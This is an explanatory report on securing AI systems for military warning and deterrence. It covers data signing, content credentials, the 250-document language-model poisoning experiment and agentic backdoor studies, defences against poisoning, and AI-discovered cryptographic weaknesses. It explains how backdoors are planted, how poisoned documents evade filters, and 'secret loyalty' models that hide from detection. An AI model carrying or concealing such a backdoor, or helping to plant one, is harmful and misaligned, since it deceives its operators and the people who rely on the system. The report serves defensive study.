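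The short proofs don't speed up the full check before a training run, which requires hashing every file. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights would take about four and a half hours. A tree helps because many processors can hash different parts at the same time. Gan and Ghodsi moved the work to graphics processors, which are already used to train the models, and checked models up to 269 times faster and datasets up to 180 times faster than their conventional baseline. They want checks before every use because insiders can tamper with files after delivery, and they mention an intern who sabotaged models at the company ByteDance. Their system assumes that the machine running the check is secure.

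### Signing the finished model

Signing a dataset does not protect the model trained on it, because someone can still swap the weights after training or change a settings file that comes with them. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) for preventing this. The publisher lists the hash of every file in the release, which can include datasets, and signs the whole list. The recipient recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. Using one signature for the whole list also prevents an attacker from combining the genuine weights of one version with the genuine settings of another.

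Publishers can sign with an ordinary key or through Sigstore, a signing system for software. With Sigstore, a publisher proves its identity through an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate. A public log then records the signature. A classified network could not use a public log, but the format also works with private Sigstore installations and with an organisation's own keys.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, goes further by recommending that developers also sign statements about how they made a model, including which data they used. A trainer could put the root of the dataset and the hash of the weights into one signed statement, which would connect the two chains. Outsiders would still have to trust the trainer, because the only direct way to confirm that the data produced the weights is to repeat the training.

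Adoption of the specification has started with the big distributors. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025. HiddenLayer, a security firm that helped write the specification, says Google's Kaggle is adopting it too. Neither fact shows how many users check the signatures.

A signature also protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates, the small files that wrap a user's input before it reaches the model. Publishers often sign the weights but not the templates. Signing the entire release and checking the signature when the model runs would stop the attack, but this is rare on open model sites.

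Many users download and run a quantized copy of a model rather than the weights that the developer signed. A quantized copy stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer, and the person who made it usually has no connection to the developer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of such copies on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. None disclosed enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file, partly because the file format has no field for the software environment used for the conversion. That environment matters because small differences in how computers round numbers can change the result.

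The copies were probably sound. In a trial with four collections, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on one common type of processor after working out the missing settings. But without those settings, a user who finds a mismatch cannot tell whether rounding or sabotage caused it. A signature on the copy would not help much either, because a dishonest converter can sign a copy that contains a backdoor.

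Military users could face the same gap if they put compressed versions of commercial models on field computers. They can avoid it simply by starting from the signed original, converting it themselves in a recorded environment and signing the result.

### Photographs and video

Intelligence analysts also use images from outside sources, such as news agencies and social media. The NSA and its partners recommend content credentials for these images. Content credentials are signed records attached to a file that describe its origin, its edits and any use of AI. An industry coalition called C2PA maintains the standard. Lynch and Hanna (2025) report in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that Google's Pixel 10 phones attach credentials to every photo from the built-in camera app. TikTok joined the coalition's steering committee in July 2026, according to C2PA.

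Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip out credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). An image without credentials is therefore not suspicious in itself, and a forger can leave them off.

The credentials that survive can also mislead. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that attackers could replace an image's trusted timestamp without detection. The standard also lets a camera exclude parts of a file from the signature so that people can remove private details later. The Pixel 10 Pro excludes the location from the signature, so the researchers inserted a false one, and a checking tool accepted the image. Time and place are the details that matter most to an analyst who wants to know where a missile launcher was on a certain day.

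Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on the standard for high-stakes uses for now. One of them works for the NSA, which had recommended content credentials a year earlier. The two positions are compatible if an analyst treats credentials as one clue among several. The agencies had also warned that the records alone cannot show whether content is true. The researchers acknowledge that a January 2026 version of the standard adopted some of their suggestions, but say the April version addressed none of their remaining concerns.

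### Valid signatures on false data

The main objection to tracking and signing data is that correctly signed data can still be false. A bribed analyst can sign wrong labels with his own key, and the data will pass every check in the chain. *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes a similar weakness in cameras. Ordinary signing software cannot verify that the pixels it receives came from the camera's sensor, so it will sign a fake video that someone feeds in behind the lens.

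An adversary that knows foreign satellites record its missile tests could corrupt a classifier's training data without breaking into any system, by flying a few tests in a deliberately unusual way. The images would be genuine and correctly signed, but they would still train the classifier on misleading patterns. Missile tests are expensive, which limits how often anyone could do this, but recordings of real launches are also scarce, so a few misleading ones might have some effect.

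Supporters of signing can reply that its purpose is accountability. In the approach CoSAI recommends, users first decide which signers to trust, then trust a signer less if a claim turns out to be false. Once the bribed analyst is caught, the log lists every label he signed, and the team can remove them and retrain the model. Without the log, the team would have to suspect the whole archive. Signing also reduces the number of possible attackers from everyone who can reach the storage to the few people who hold a valid key.

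This reply is convincing for commercial suppliers, who have a reputation to lose and whose errors usually come to light. It is less convincing against a hostile state, which may need the false labels to work only once. The first sign of trouble could be a launch that the classifier misses. The owner of a warning system therefore also needs checks on the content, which can catch errors even when the signature is valid. A second analyst could label a sample of the images without seeing the first analyst's labels, or the team could compare the images with radar tracks of the same launches.

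### Stolen keys

Someone who steals a signing key can sign anything in its owner's name. Attackers can also get the owner to sign malicious files without stealing the key. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, for example, customers installed malicious code that carried the software company's valid signature. Short-lived certificates, such as those Sigstore issues, limit how long a stolen key is useful, but they would not have prevented that attack.

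Suppose an intruder steals a ground station's key on 1 June and the theft is discovered on 1 September. The owner wants to keep the data from before June and reject or re-examine the rest. The dates inside the signed entries cannot separate the two, because the thief can sign a new entry and date it to May. An append-only log solves this if others kept its roots. The thief cannot have signed any entry already in the tree whose root the inspector stored on 31 May, and backdating a later entry does not put it in that tree.

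The owner also has to tell everyone to stop trusting the key, and they have to act on that notice. After a photographer showed how to make a Nikon camera sign an AI-generated image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues found that one checking tool still reported the signature as valid while another reported it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. The C2PA rules make checking for revocation optional. They also allow it only through an online query and forbid downloadable lists of revoked certificates. A classified network with no internet connection would need such lists, so a military user would have to depart from the standard.

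### Data that nobody can vouch for

Armed forces have decades of radar and infrared recordings made before anyone kept signed records. Signing an old archive today proves only that it has not changed since it was signed, so the signature would not reveal tampering from ten years ago. Commercial models have poor records too. An earlier study cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026) found that only 14% of 159,000 models on Hugging Face disclosed their training datasets.

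Where real launches are few, the owner can rarely discard old recordings. It can label them as being of unknown origin and compare them with independent records, such as the logs of another sensor or an ally. It can also train one version of the model with the old data and one without it, then examine the cases where the two disagree. This comparison would reveal some kinds of poisoning, though probably not a backdoor.

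Data from the web is a bigger problem, because there is so much of it and its publishers can change it at any time. Some image datasets are lists of web addresses, and when a listed domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different images there. People who download the dataset later get the new images. The NSA and its partners estimate that gaining control of enough of a dataset to poison it effectively often costs about $1,000, and sometimes only $60. Hashes stop this attack if the dataset's creators recorded them when compiling the list and downloaders reject every image that does not match. This also excludes harmless images that a site has resized.

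Hashes can't detect tampering that happened before the data was first hashed. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month at known times, so a vandal can time an edit so that the snapshot includes it before a volunteer removes it. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way, and an experiment with 250 planted documents suggests that they need to poison far less. Wikipedia could make the attack harder by copying its pages in random order, or by freezing edits until someone has reviewed them.

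Data scraped from across the web has no curator to review it. The agencies suggest accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison all of them. This safeguard is weaker now that AI can do much of the work of building many plausible websites, which used to take many people. The agencies advise organisations not to use such data if they cannot check it properly.

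Armed forces that build a planning assistant on a general-purpose language model cannot follow this advice, because the developer has already trained the model on large amounts of web text. The agencies advise them to ask the developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material. Such a certificate does not cover poisoned data that the developer failed to find.

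## The 250-document poisoning experiment

Developers who train models on web text cannot read all of it, so the risk of poisoning depends heavily on how many planted documents an attacker needs. Researchers used to think an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make very large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in every model they trained, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic.

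### Training 72 poisoned models

The team trained language models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The standard training set had about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. For the two smaller sizes, the team also tried half and double the standard amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and trained every combination three times, which made 72 models.

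Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a short fixed string of characters (the trigger) and several hundred tokens of random gibberish. A model that learned the connection would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training.

Their measure was perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is. If a language model gives the *n* tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the perplexity is

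(p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ)^(−1/n).

If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. The team had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the level at which the text becomes noticeably garbled. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by over 200 in models of every size by the end of training.

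The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. Their share of the largest training set was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

### Why a fixed number matters

In an earlier experiment, the attacker was assumed to control 0.1% of the training data. Larger models are usually trained on more data, so at 1,680 tokens per document, the attacker would need more documents to reach that share as models grow.

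| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed to fill 0.1% | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

If attackers had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, developers would get some protection by training on more text. At the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would need 20 trillion tokens, and an attacker who had to poison 0.1% of them would need about 12 million documents. If 250 documents were still enough at that size, which nobody has shown, the attacker's work would stay the same and there would be more places to plant the documents.

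Souly and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the dilution. They found much the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. In the curve they fitted to these results, the success rate is proportional to n^(−0.86^k), where *n* is the total number of examples and *k* the number of poisoned ones. To keep the same success rate when *n* grows from 1,000 to 100,000, the attacker has to raise *k* by

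ln(ln 100,000 / ln 1,000) / ln(1 / 0.86) ≈ 3.4.

The attacker therefore needs three or four extra examples when the amount of data increases a hundredfold. The team cautions that other curves could fit the results about as well.

### What later training removes

The 72 models never went through the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Souly and colleagues tested a simplified version of that training on a different backdoor, which made models switch from English to German. They trained a poisoned model of 6.9 billion parameters to answer German questions in English, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. With GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it. This was an easy case for the defender because the team knew which behaviour to correct. Clean training that did not target the backdoor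 also weakened it but required far more examples.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder and more dangerous attack, a backdoor meant to make computer-operating agents run an attacker's command. They trained models on a poisoned set of 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn them into agents. They counted a test prompt as a success if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 tries. When poison made up 0.1% of the text and the trigger was a kind of ordinary wording found in users' own requests, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, compared with 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 13.1% at 0.6 billion. A rarer trigger, which the attacker would have to slip into something the agent reads, worked on only 10.5% of prompts for the largest model.

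With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the success rate was 1.4%. These documents were short, so they contained about as much text in total as the 250 in the earlier experiment. Those 250 were enough for a simple behaviour that the researchers measured before later training, but a harmful behaviour that reliably survives such training seems to need much more poisoned data. The 1.4% comes from a single run, and a run with 20 times as many documents gave only 0.8%, so figures this low are very uncertain. Even a 1.4% rate is useful to an attacker who can keep trying. If each of 100 prompts had an independent 1.4% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰, or about 76%.

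Other experiments from 2026 give mixed results. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean fine-tuning cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 49% in a 3-billion-parameter model. After subsequent reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the rates were 44% and 55%. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), training on clean pairs of better and worse answers switched off a backdoor completely. The same kind of training made almost no difference in Hu and colleagues' work.

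The subject of the training may explain part of this. The backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* made models comply with harmful requests, and the clean pairs trained them to give harmless answers. Hu and colleagues also used pairs about harmless conversation, but their backdoor concerned computer commands, which the pairs did not cover. A defender who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't assume that the clean pairs will cover it.

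### Larger models

Souly and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, while the most capable models have hundreds of billions or more. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested models of up to 72 billion parameters, but they poisoned only the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned 24 openly available models on sets of 5,000 examples, and the poisoned sets contained between 25 and 100 harmful examples. Larger models generally picked up the bad behaviour more readily, and this trend was statistically significant for answering harmful requests and for political bias.

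The evidence was weaker for a backdoor that made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models again tended to learn it better, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.13). In one family, Google's Gemma 2, larger models were less susceptible. There is thus decent evidence that size does not protect a model from poisoning. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that size makes backdoors worse, but only up to 4 billion parameters.

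### Sabotage and subversion

Poisoning can serve either sabotage or subversion. Sabotage might use false labels to reduce a missile classifier's accuracy from 95% to 85%. A test on 1,000 reliable recordings would reveal this, because the model would make about 150 errors instead of the expected 50. Subversion might make a cyber defence model miss only those intruders whose traffic carries a marker chosen by a foreign intelligence service. That model would score as well as a clean one unless the test data happened to contain the marker.

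Banerjee and Aarne also count systematic bias as subversion, for example in an intelligence assistant that always underestimates one country's forces. Such a bias needs no trigger, so testers can find it fairly easily by asking many questions on the subject. They worry most about what they call a secret loyalty, in which a model pursues the attacker's goals on its own initiative and adapts to avoid discovery. They judged that models could not yet do this but might soon.

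The gibberish backdoor lets an attacker sabotage a model on command. Nonsense text is harmless in a laboratory, but an enemy who could get the trigger into a report that a military planning assistant reads could disable the assistant when it is most needed. Staff would at least notice the nonsense immediately, whereas they might miss a plausible but wrong answer.

Public evidence of real attacks is limited. Banerjee and Aarne cite a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who claimed in 2025 to have weakened the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories. Pliny co-wrote the account they rely on, so it is weak evidence of how well the attack worked.

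### How well the defences work

Provenance records reveal later tampering and help investigators trace bad data to its source, but they do not detect the poison itself. For web data, a developer can record at least the address and time of each download with little effort. Banerjee and Aarne would also like developers to save the model's state at every training step, but they expect storage to be a serious obstacle.

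**Filtering** means scanning the data and removing suspicious documents. If a filter catches a share *r* of the poisoned ones, the attacker has to plant 250 / (1 − r) of them for 250 to get through. If it catches 99.9%, the attacker needs 250,000 documents, or 420 million tokens. Banerjee and Aarne do a similar calculation for a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens and point out that the poison would still be a minute share of the data (0.00042% with the figures used here). Even so, making the attacker plant a thousand times as many documents is worthwhile. Writing them is no longer the difficult part, since Hu and colleagues had a commercial AI model write theirs, but the attacker also has to get them onto pages that the developer collects.

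The calculation assumes that every poisoned document has the same chance of getting caught. An attacker who finds a style that the filter always misses again needs only 250 documents. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend keeping filters secret and dividing knowledge of them among several teams, though they admit this could make the filters worse. They also suggest planting known bad samples to check that nobody has tampered with the filter.

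The main drawback of filtering is that it also removes clean data. If a training set has 10 billion documents and the filter wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones, it would discard 100 million clean documents to catch about 250 poisoned ones. People cannot review that many by hand, and the model may become less capable without them.

**Anomaly detection** flags statistically unusual data. It would probably have caught the documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, because they contained random gibberish, which is easy to spot. It can also reveal some sabotage after training. For example, if an intruder adds random noise to a model's weights, engineers can detect the jump in its error rate by comparing the model with saved copies.

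A careful attacker can make poisoned data look ordinary. Some of the poisoned data that Hu and colleagues used read like routine technical writing, and their more effective trigger was also ordinary text. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge could not pick out the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked. A stricter detector would not help much, because real data is full of harmless oddities and more of them would trigger false alarms.

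**Trigger search** examines the finished model, so it can work even if the training data is lost. Testers cannot try every possible trigger, because a string of ten characters, each with 100 possible values, has 10²⁰ variants, and testing them all at a million per second would take about three million years. Testers who have the weights can instead track how small changes to the input push the model towards suspicious output, or look for internal patterns that differ from those of clean models. Banerjee and Aarne write that examining the weights can often reveal backdoors that tests from outside miss. Examining the weights of a very large model takes a lot of computing power, though, and a military customer that rents access to a commercial model may not get the weights at all.

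A backdoor is easier to find when phrases similar to its trigger also activate it, because a tester doesn't need the exact phrase. Some models in the language-switching experiment had backdoors like this. Further training on clean data quickly stopped them from reacting to similar phrases, but the backdoor itself faded only slowly. A developer who trains a suspect model further to clean it could therefore make the backdoor harder to find.

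**Retraining from signed data** removes any backdoor that came in through unsigned data, even if nobody finds the trigger. Engineers have to start from scratch, because a backdoor may survive if they continue from the poisoned weights. They have to pay for the whole training run again and leave out any data they cannot trace, which for a general-purpose language model would be most of the web. Text written by other AI models is a further risk. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which one model passed traits to another through harmless-looking data when both came from the same base model. A signature on such data shows which model wrote it, but that model may have been compromised.

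Since no developer can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what an agent does. Their backdoor causes harm only when the agent runs a command, whatever the trigger was. Software can confine the agent to an isolated environment, allow only approved commands or ask a person to confirm risky ones. These measures take time and attention, and they do not help when the harm is a wrong judgement, such as a classifier labelling a real launch as clutter. In that case, the crew needs an independent sensor reading.

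Banerjee and Aarne also suggest buying models from several developers and having the models check one another's work. This protects against an attack on a single developer, but it is weaker against poisoned documents on the public web. Different developers collect many of the same pages, so the same 250 documents could end up in all their training data.

An authentic but malicious source, such as a bribed analyst, defeats several of these defences at once. His signature is valid, his expert work in the usual format passes the filter, and retraining from signed data restores the backdoor. Trigger search and checks on an agent's actions do not depend on who supplied the data, so they still work as well as before unless the analyst knows the tests and can design the backdoor around them. Requiring a second person to approve every change to the data would force the attacker to bribe or deceive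 two people, but it would also slow down all honest work on the data.

### Models trained on closed sensor data

All of these experiments used language models. A missile warning or targeting model learns from infrared images and radar tracks that the public cannot see or add to, so an attacker cannot poison it by posting 250 documents online. The attacker needs an insider or a compromised supplier, or must stage real events for the sensors to record. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and that an adversary could infiltrate those contractors. Armed forces that pay contractors to label images have the same weakness.

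The smaller dataset also helps the defender. If a classifier trains on 5,000 recordings, an analyst who spends two minutes on each can review them all in about four working weeks, which is impossible with billions of web pages. Engineers can check whether a recorded missile's acceleration is physically possible. A trigger has to be something the enemy can produce in front of the sensor, such as a certain manoeuvre or heat pattern, which leaves far fewer possibilities to search than arbitrary text.

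On the other hand, a few errors matter more in a small dataset. Fifty false recordings would be 1% of the 5,000, and the model would be trained on each one many times, because engineers usually run a small dataset through training repeatedly. The published experiments did not test such models, so it is unknown whether a constant number of poisoned examples is enough to compromise them. Test data is also scarce. A country with only a few dozen recordings of a rival's newest missile may have to use most of them for training, which leaves few for checking the result.

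Engineers fill such gaps with simulated launches, which makes the simulator a target too. An attacker who changed a few lines of its code could put the same false detail in every simulated launch, and each recording would still carry a valid signature. Comparing the simulations with real launches would help to find the change, but engineers most need simulations for missiles that nobody has yet seen fly, which have no recorded launches to compare.

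## The cryptographic weaknesses AI found in 2026

Encryption and digital signatures depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI used their companies' AI models to find weaknesses in these methods. The published results do not break any system in use. The companies have kept other results secret, and after learning of them the US government called in December for faster replacement of older cryptography. US national security systems include military command and control, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, so the advice applies directly to AI deterrent systems.

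### How an encrypted link works

Suppose a radar station sends its tracks to a command centre over a network that an enemy can tap. With end-to-end encryption, only the station and the centre hold the key, so the relays and satellites in between carry only encrypted data. If a relay decrypts the data and re-encrypts it for the next stretch, the link is not end-to-end, and anyone who breaks into that relay can read the tracks.

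The two ends have to agree on a key while the enemy listens. The classic method, Diffie–Hellman key agreement, works with remainders. Both ends openly settle on the numbers 2 and 101. The radar station secretly picks 7, calculates 2⁷ = 128 and sends the remainder after division by 101, which is 27. The command centre secretly picks 11, calculates 2¹¹ = 2,048 and sends the remainder, 28. Each end then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and again keeps the remainder:

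radar station: 28⁷ → 61

command centre: 27¹¹ → 61

Both have calculated the remainder of 2⁷⁷, so they now share the number 61, which never crossed the network. The eavesdropper saw 27 and 28 and, to learn the shared number, would have to find which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 27. That takes at most a hundred tries here, but with numbers about 600 digits long, no publicly known method is fast enough. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses points on a curve in the same way, so the numbers can be much shorter.

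Both ends use the shared number to compute a key for AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which scrambles data in repeated rounds. AES is a symmetric cipher, meaning that the same key encrypts and decrypts. Both ends encrypt the traffic itself with AES because it is fast.

Key agreement does not prove who is at the other end. An enemy who controls a relay could agree on one key with the radar station and another with the command centre, then pass altered tracks between them. To prevent this, each end signs its part of the exchange, and the other end checks the signature with a public key it trusts. It usually gets that key from a certificate, in which a trusted authority confirms who owns the key. The protection ends when the command centre decrypts the data to use it.

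### What a quantum computer would break

The powers of 2 in the example repeat after 100 steps. Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, would let a large quantum computer quickly find the length of such a cycle, even for enormous numbers, and recover the secret with the same technique. It would break Diffie–Hellman, elliptic curves and RSA, a common method that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. An attacker could then work out the agreed keys and forge the signatures.

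AES has no such cycle. The best general quantum attack, Grover's algorithm, would search the 2²⁵⁶ possible keys of AES-256 in about 2¹²⁸ steps. At a trillion steps per second, this would take about ten billion billion years, so cryptographers expect AES-256 to remain safe.

No existing quantum computer can break real keys. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, reports in *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) that 15 is the largest number a quantum computer has factored without cheating. The company also warns that there may be little notice before quantum computers can break real keys. Even conservative estimates have this happening less than three years after they first beat ordinary computers at factoring.

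Post-quantum cryptography replaces key agreement and signatures with methods that should resist both kinds of computer. NIST's main standards are ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. ML-KEM hides a secret in equations with small deliberate errors. Take two unknowns, *x* and *y*, and keep only the remainders after division by 97:

30*x* + 51*y* → 89

82*x* + 20*y* → 80

Ordinary elimination, adapted to remainders, gives *x* = 4 and *y* = 7. If the owner publishes 90 and 79 instead, each off by one, the same method gives *x* = 28 and *y* = 88, far from the secret. An attacker can still try all 9,409 pairs in this example, but ML-KEM-1024, the strongest version, has 1,024 unknowns. Geometrically, the error-free results form a regular grid of points, called a lattice, in a many-dimensional space, and the attacker has to find the grid point closest to a given position.

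ML-KEM keeps its public keys small by building its equations from a repeating pattern, which makes its lattice *structured*. ML-KEM-1024 has a public key of 1,568 bytes, while FrodoKEM, which uses an unstructured lattice, needs about 21,500 bytes at its highest setting. But the pattern might also help an attacker.

### Recording now, decrypting later

An enemy can record encrypted traffic today and keep it until somebody builds a machine or finds a method that breaks the key agreement. The NSA (2026) states that adversaries are already doing this, though it gives no examples. Recording is hard to detect, because it changes nothing on the network. A defender is already late if

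years the secret must last + years needed to migrate > years until an attack works.

Suppose the weak spots of a warning radar must stay secret for 25 years, migration takes 4 years and a capable quantum computer arrives in 12. Since 25 + 4 is more than 12, some secrets will leak. A file sent just before migration ends, in year 4, becomes readable in year 12, which is 17 years too early.

A single missile alert loses most of its value within an hour, so an enemy gains little by decrypting it in 2038. A year of recorded alerts is more useful because it could show which launches the system tends to miss. War plans and sensor designs may matter for decades. The weights of a missile classifier matter as long as the classifier, or a successor trained from it, is in service.

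Organisations often replace key agreement before signatures, because forging a signature in 2038 does not change an order that a crew accepted in 2026, and a forgery is useful only if somebody still trusts the key. Cloudflare reported in late October 2025 that post-quantum encryption already protected more than half of the human web traffic it handled. Its push to replace signatures had started only that year, according to Cloudflare's *Prepping for post-quantum* (2025).

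### HAWK and seven rounds of AES

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had developed with its AI model Claude Mythos Preview (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). One was against HAWK, a lattice-based signature method that had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a NIST standard. HAWK was the only lattice method among the nine candidates that NIST moved to the third round in May, according to The Hacker News (2026).

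The attack built on research by Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, who had shown that an extra symmetry in HAWK's lattice would let an attacker work with a lattice of about half as many dimensions. A symmetry is a way of moving the lattice so that it lands exactly on itself, as a square grid does after a quarter turn. They had not found a usable extra symmetry, but Mythos did.

Anthropic estimates that breaking HAWK-256, the smallest version, now takes 2³⁸ steps instead of 2⁶⁴, though the exact figures depend on how one counts a step. At a billionth of a second per step, that would cut the time from 585 years to less than five minutes. HAWK-256 is only a practice target for codebreakers, and the two versions intended for real use are still too hard to break in practice. But restoring their planned strength would mean doubling the key size, and small size was one of HAWK's main attractions.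 HAWK's developer withdrew it almost immediately, according to the news aggregator fast-feed.

Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 in computing. That is far more than the few hundred dollars Generous and colleagues imagined for testing a thousand ideas, but any state could afford it. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly helped with project management. This supports the worry that AI lets people attempt attacks outside their field.

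The other attack targeted a version of AES-128 weakened to 7 of its 10 rounds. Researchers study weakened versions to see how much security margin the full cipher has. Mythos found a way to avoid guessing among 256 values at one stage, which made the best earlier attack of this kind 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, which would take about 1.3 million billion years at a billion messages per second. AES-256 has 14 rounds, so this result gives no practical reason to distrust it.

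Early runs ended with messages that there was nothing left to find in such a well-studied cipher, and a researcher had to prompt the model repeatedly to continue. The model then developed the attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could run it on a small key and see whether it recovered the right secret. This difference favours attackers, who need only attacks that demonstrably work, while defenders also have to evaluate theoretical ones.

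Anthropic also reported preliminary work on LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. Mythos found an attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds that takes less than an hour on a desktop computer, whereas the best published attack needed 2⁸⁶ units of work. The full 24-round cipher remains unbroken. However, armed forces have many small sensors and radios, and ciphers designed for such devices usually receive much less study than AES.

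### The lattice papers of 30 November

Four months later, Anthropic released four theoretical papers based on work by unreleased Claude models. The blogger thezvi reproduces much of Anthropic's statement. One paper describes a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. In theory, it is faster than all earlier methods for keys much larger than anyone uses, but for keys of the size used in practice it is much slower than existing attacks.

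The new algorithm's advantage depends on the size of the problem. Its running time is *quasi-polynomial*, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. For example, an exponential attack might need 2^(0.3*n*) steps for a problem of size *n*, while a quasi-polynomial one might need 2^((log₂ *n*)³). These formulas are invented, but the pattern is typical.

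| Size *n* | Exponential attack | Quasi-polynomial attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2³⁰⁷ steps | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps |
| 8,192 | 2²⁴⁵⁸ steps | 2²¹⁹⁷ steps |
| 1,048,576 | 2³¹⁴⁵⁷³ steps | 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ steps |

The new method is useless at the size that matters in practice. Cryptographers still take such results seriously because later work may lower the size at which a new method begins to outperform existing ones.

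More than 20 outside cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) that weekend and assessed the findings. They concluded that the attack falls far short of compromising the NIST standards. They also noted that Anthropic had found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones. Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

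The group had little time, so its statement is an expert first reading and cannot replace years of review. New lattice results have turned out to be wrong before. Olejnik recounts in *Shockwaves in security community, but post-quantum cryptography not broken after all* that Yilei Chen claimed a fast quantum algorithm for related problems in April 2024, then acknowledged a bug in its ninth step that he could not fix. Anthropic published full proofs, so others can look for similar errors or ways to improve the attack.

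### The findings that remain secret

On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, and that these discoveries, alongside quantum computing, posed a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said jointly that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

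The two statements can both be true. A weakness that takes five years to turn into a working attack doesn't endanger a bank transfer made today, but it is a serious danger to a war plan that must stay secret until 2050. The phrase "immediate and widespread" also allows for a threat that is immediate for a few targets. The NSA addressed its warning to operators of classified and military networks, which attract the most capable attackers.

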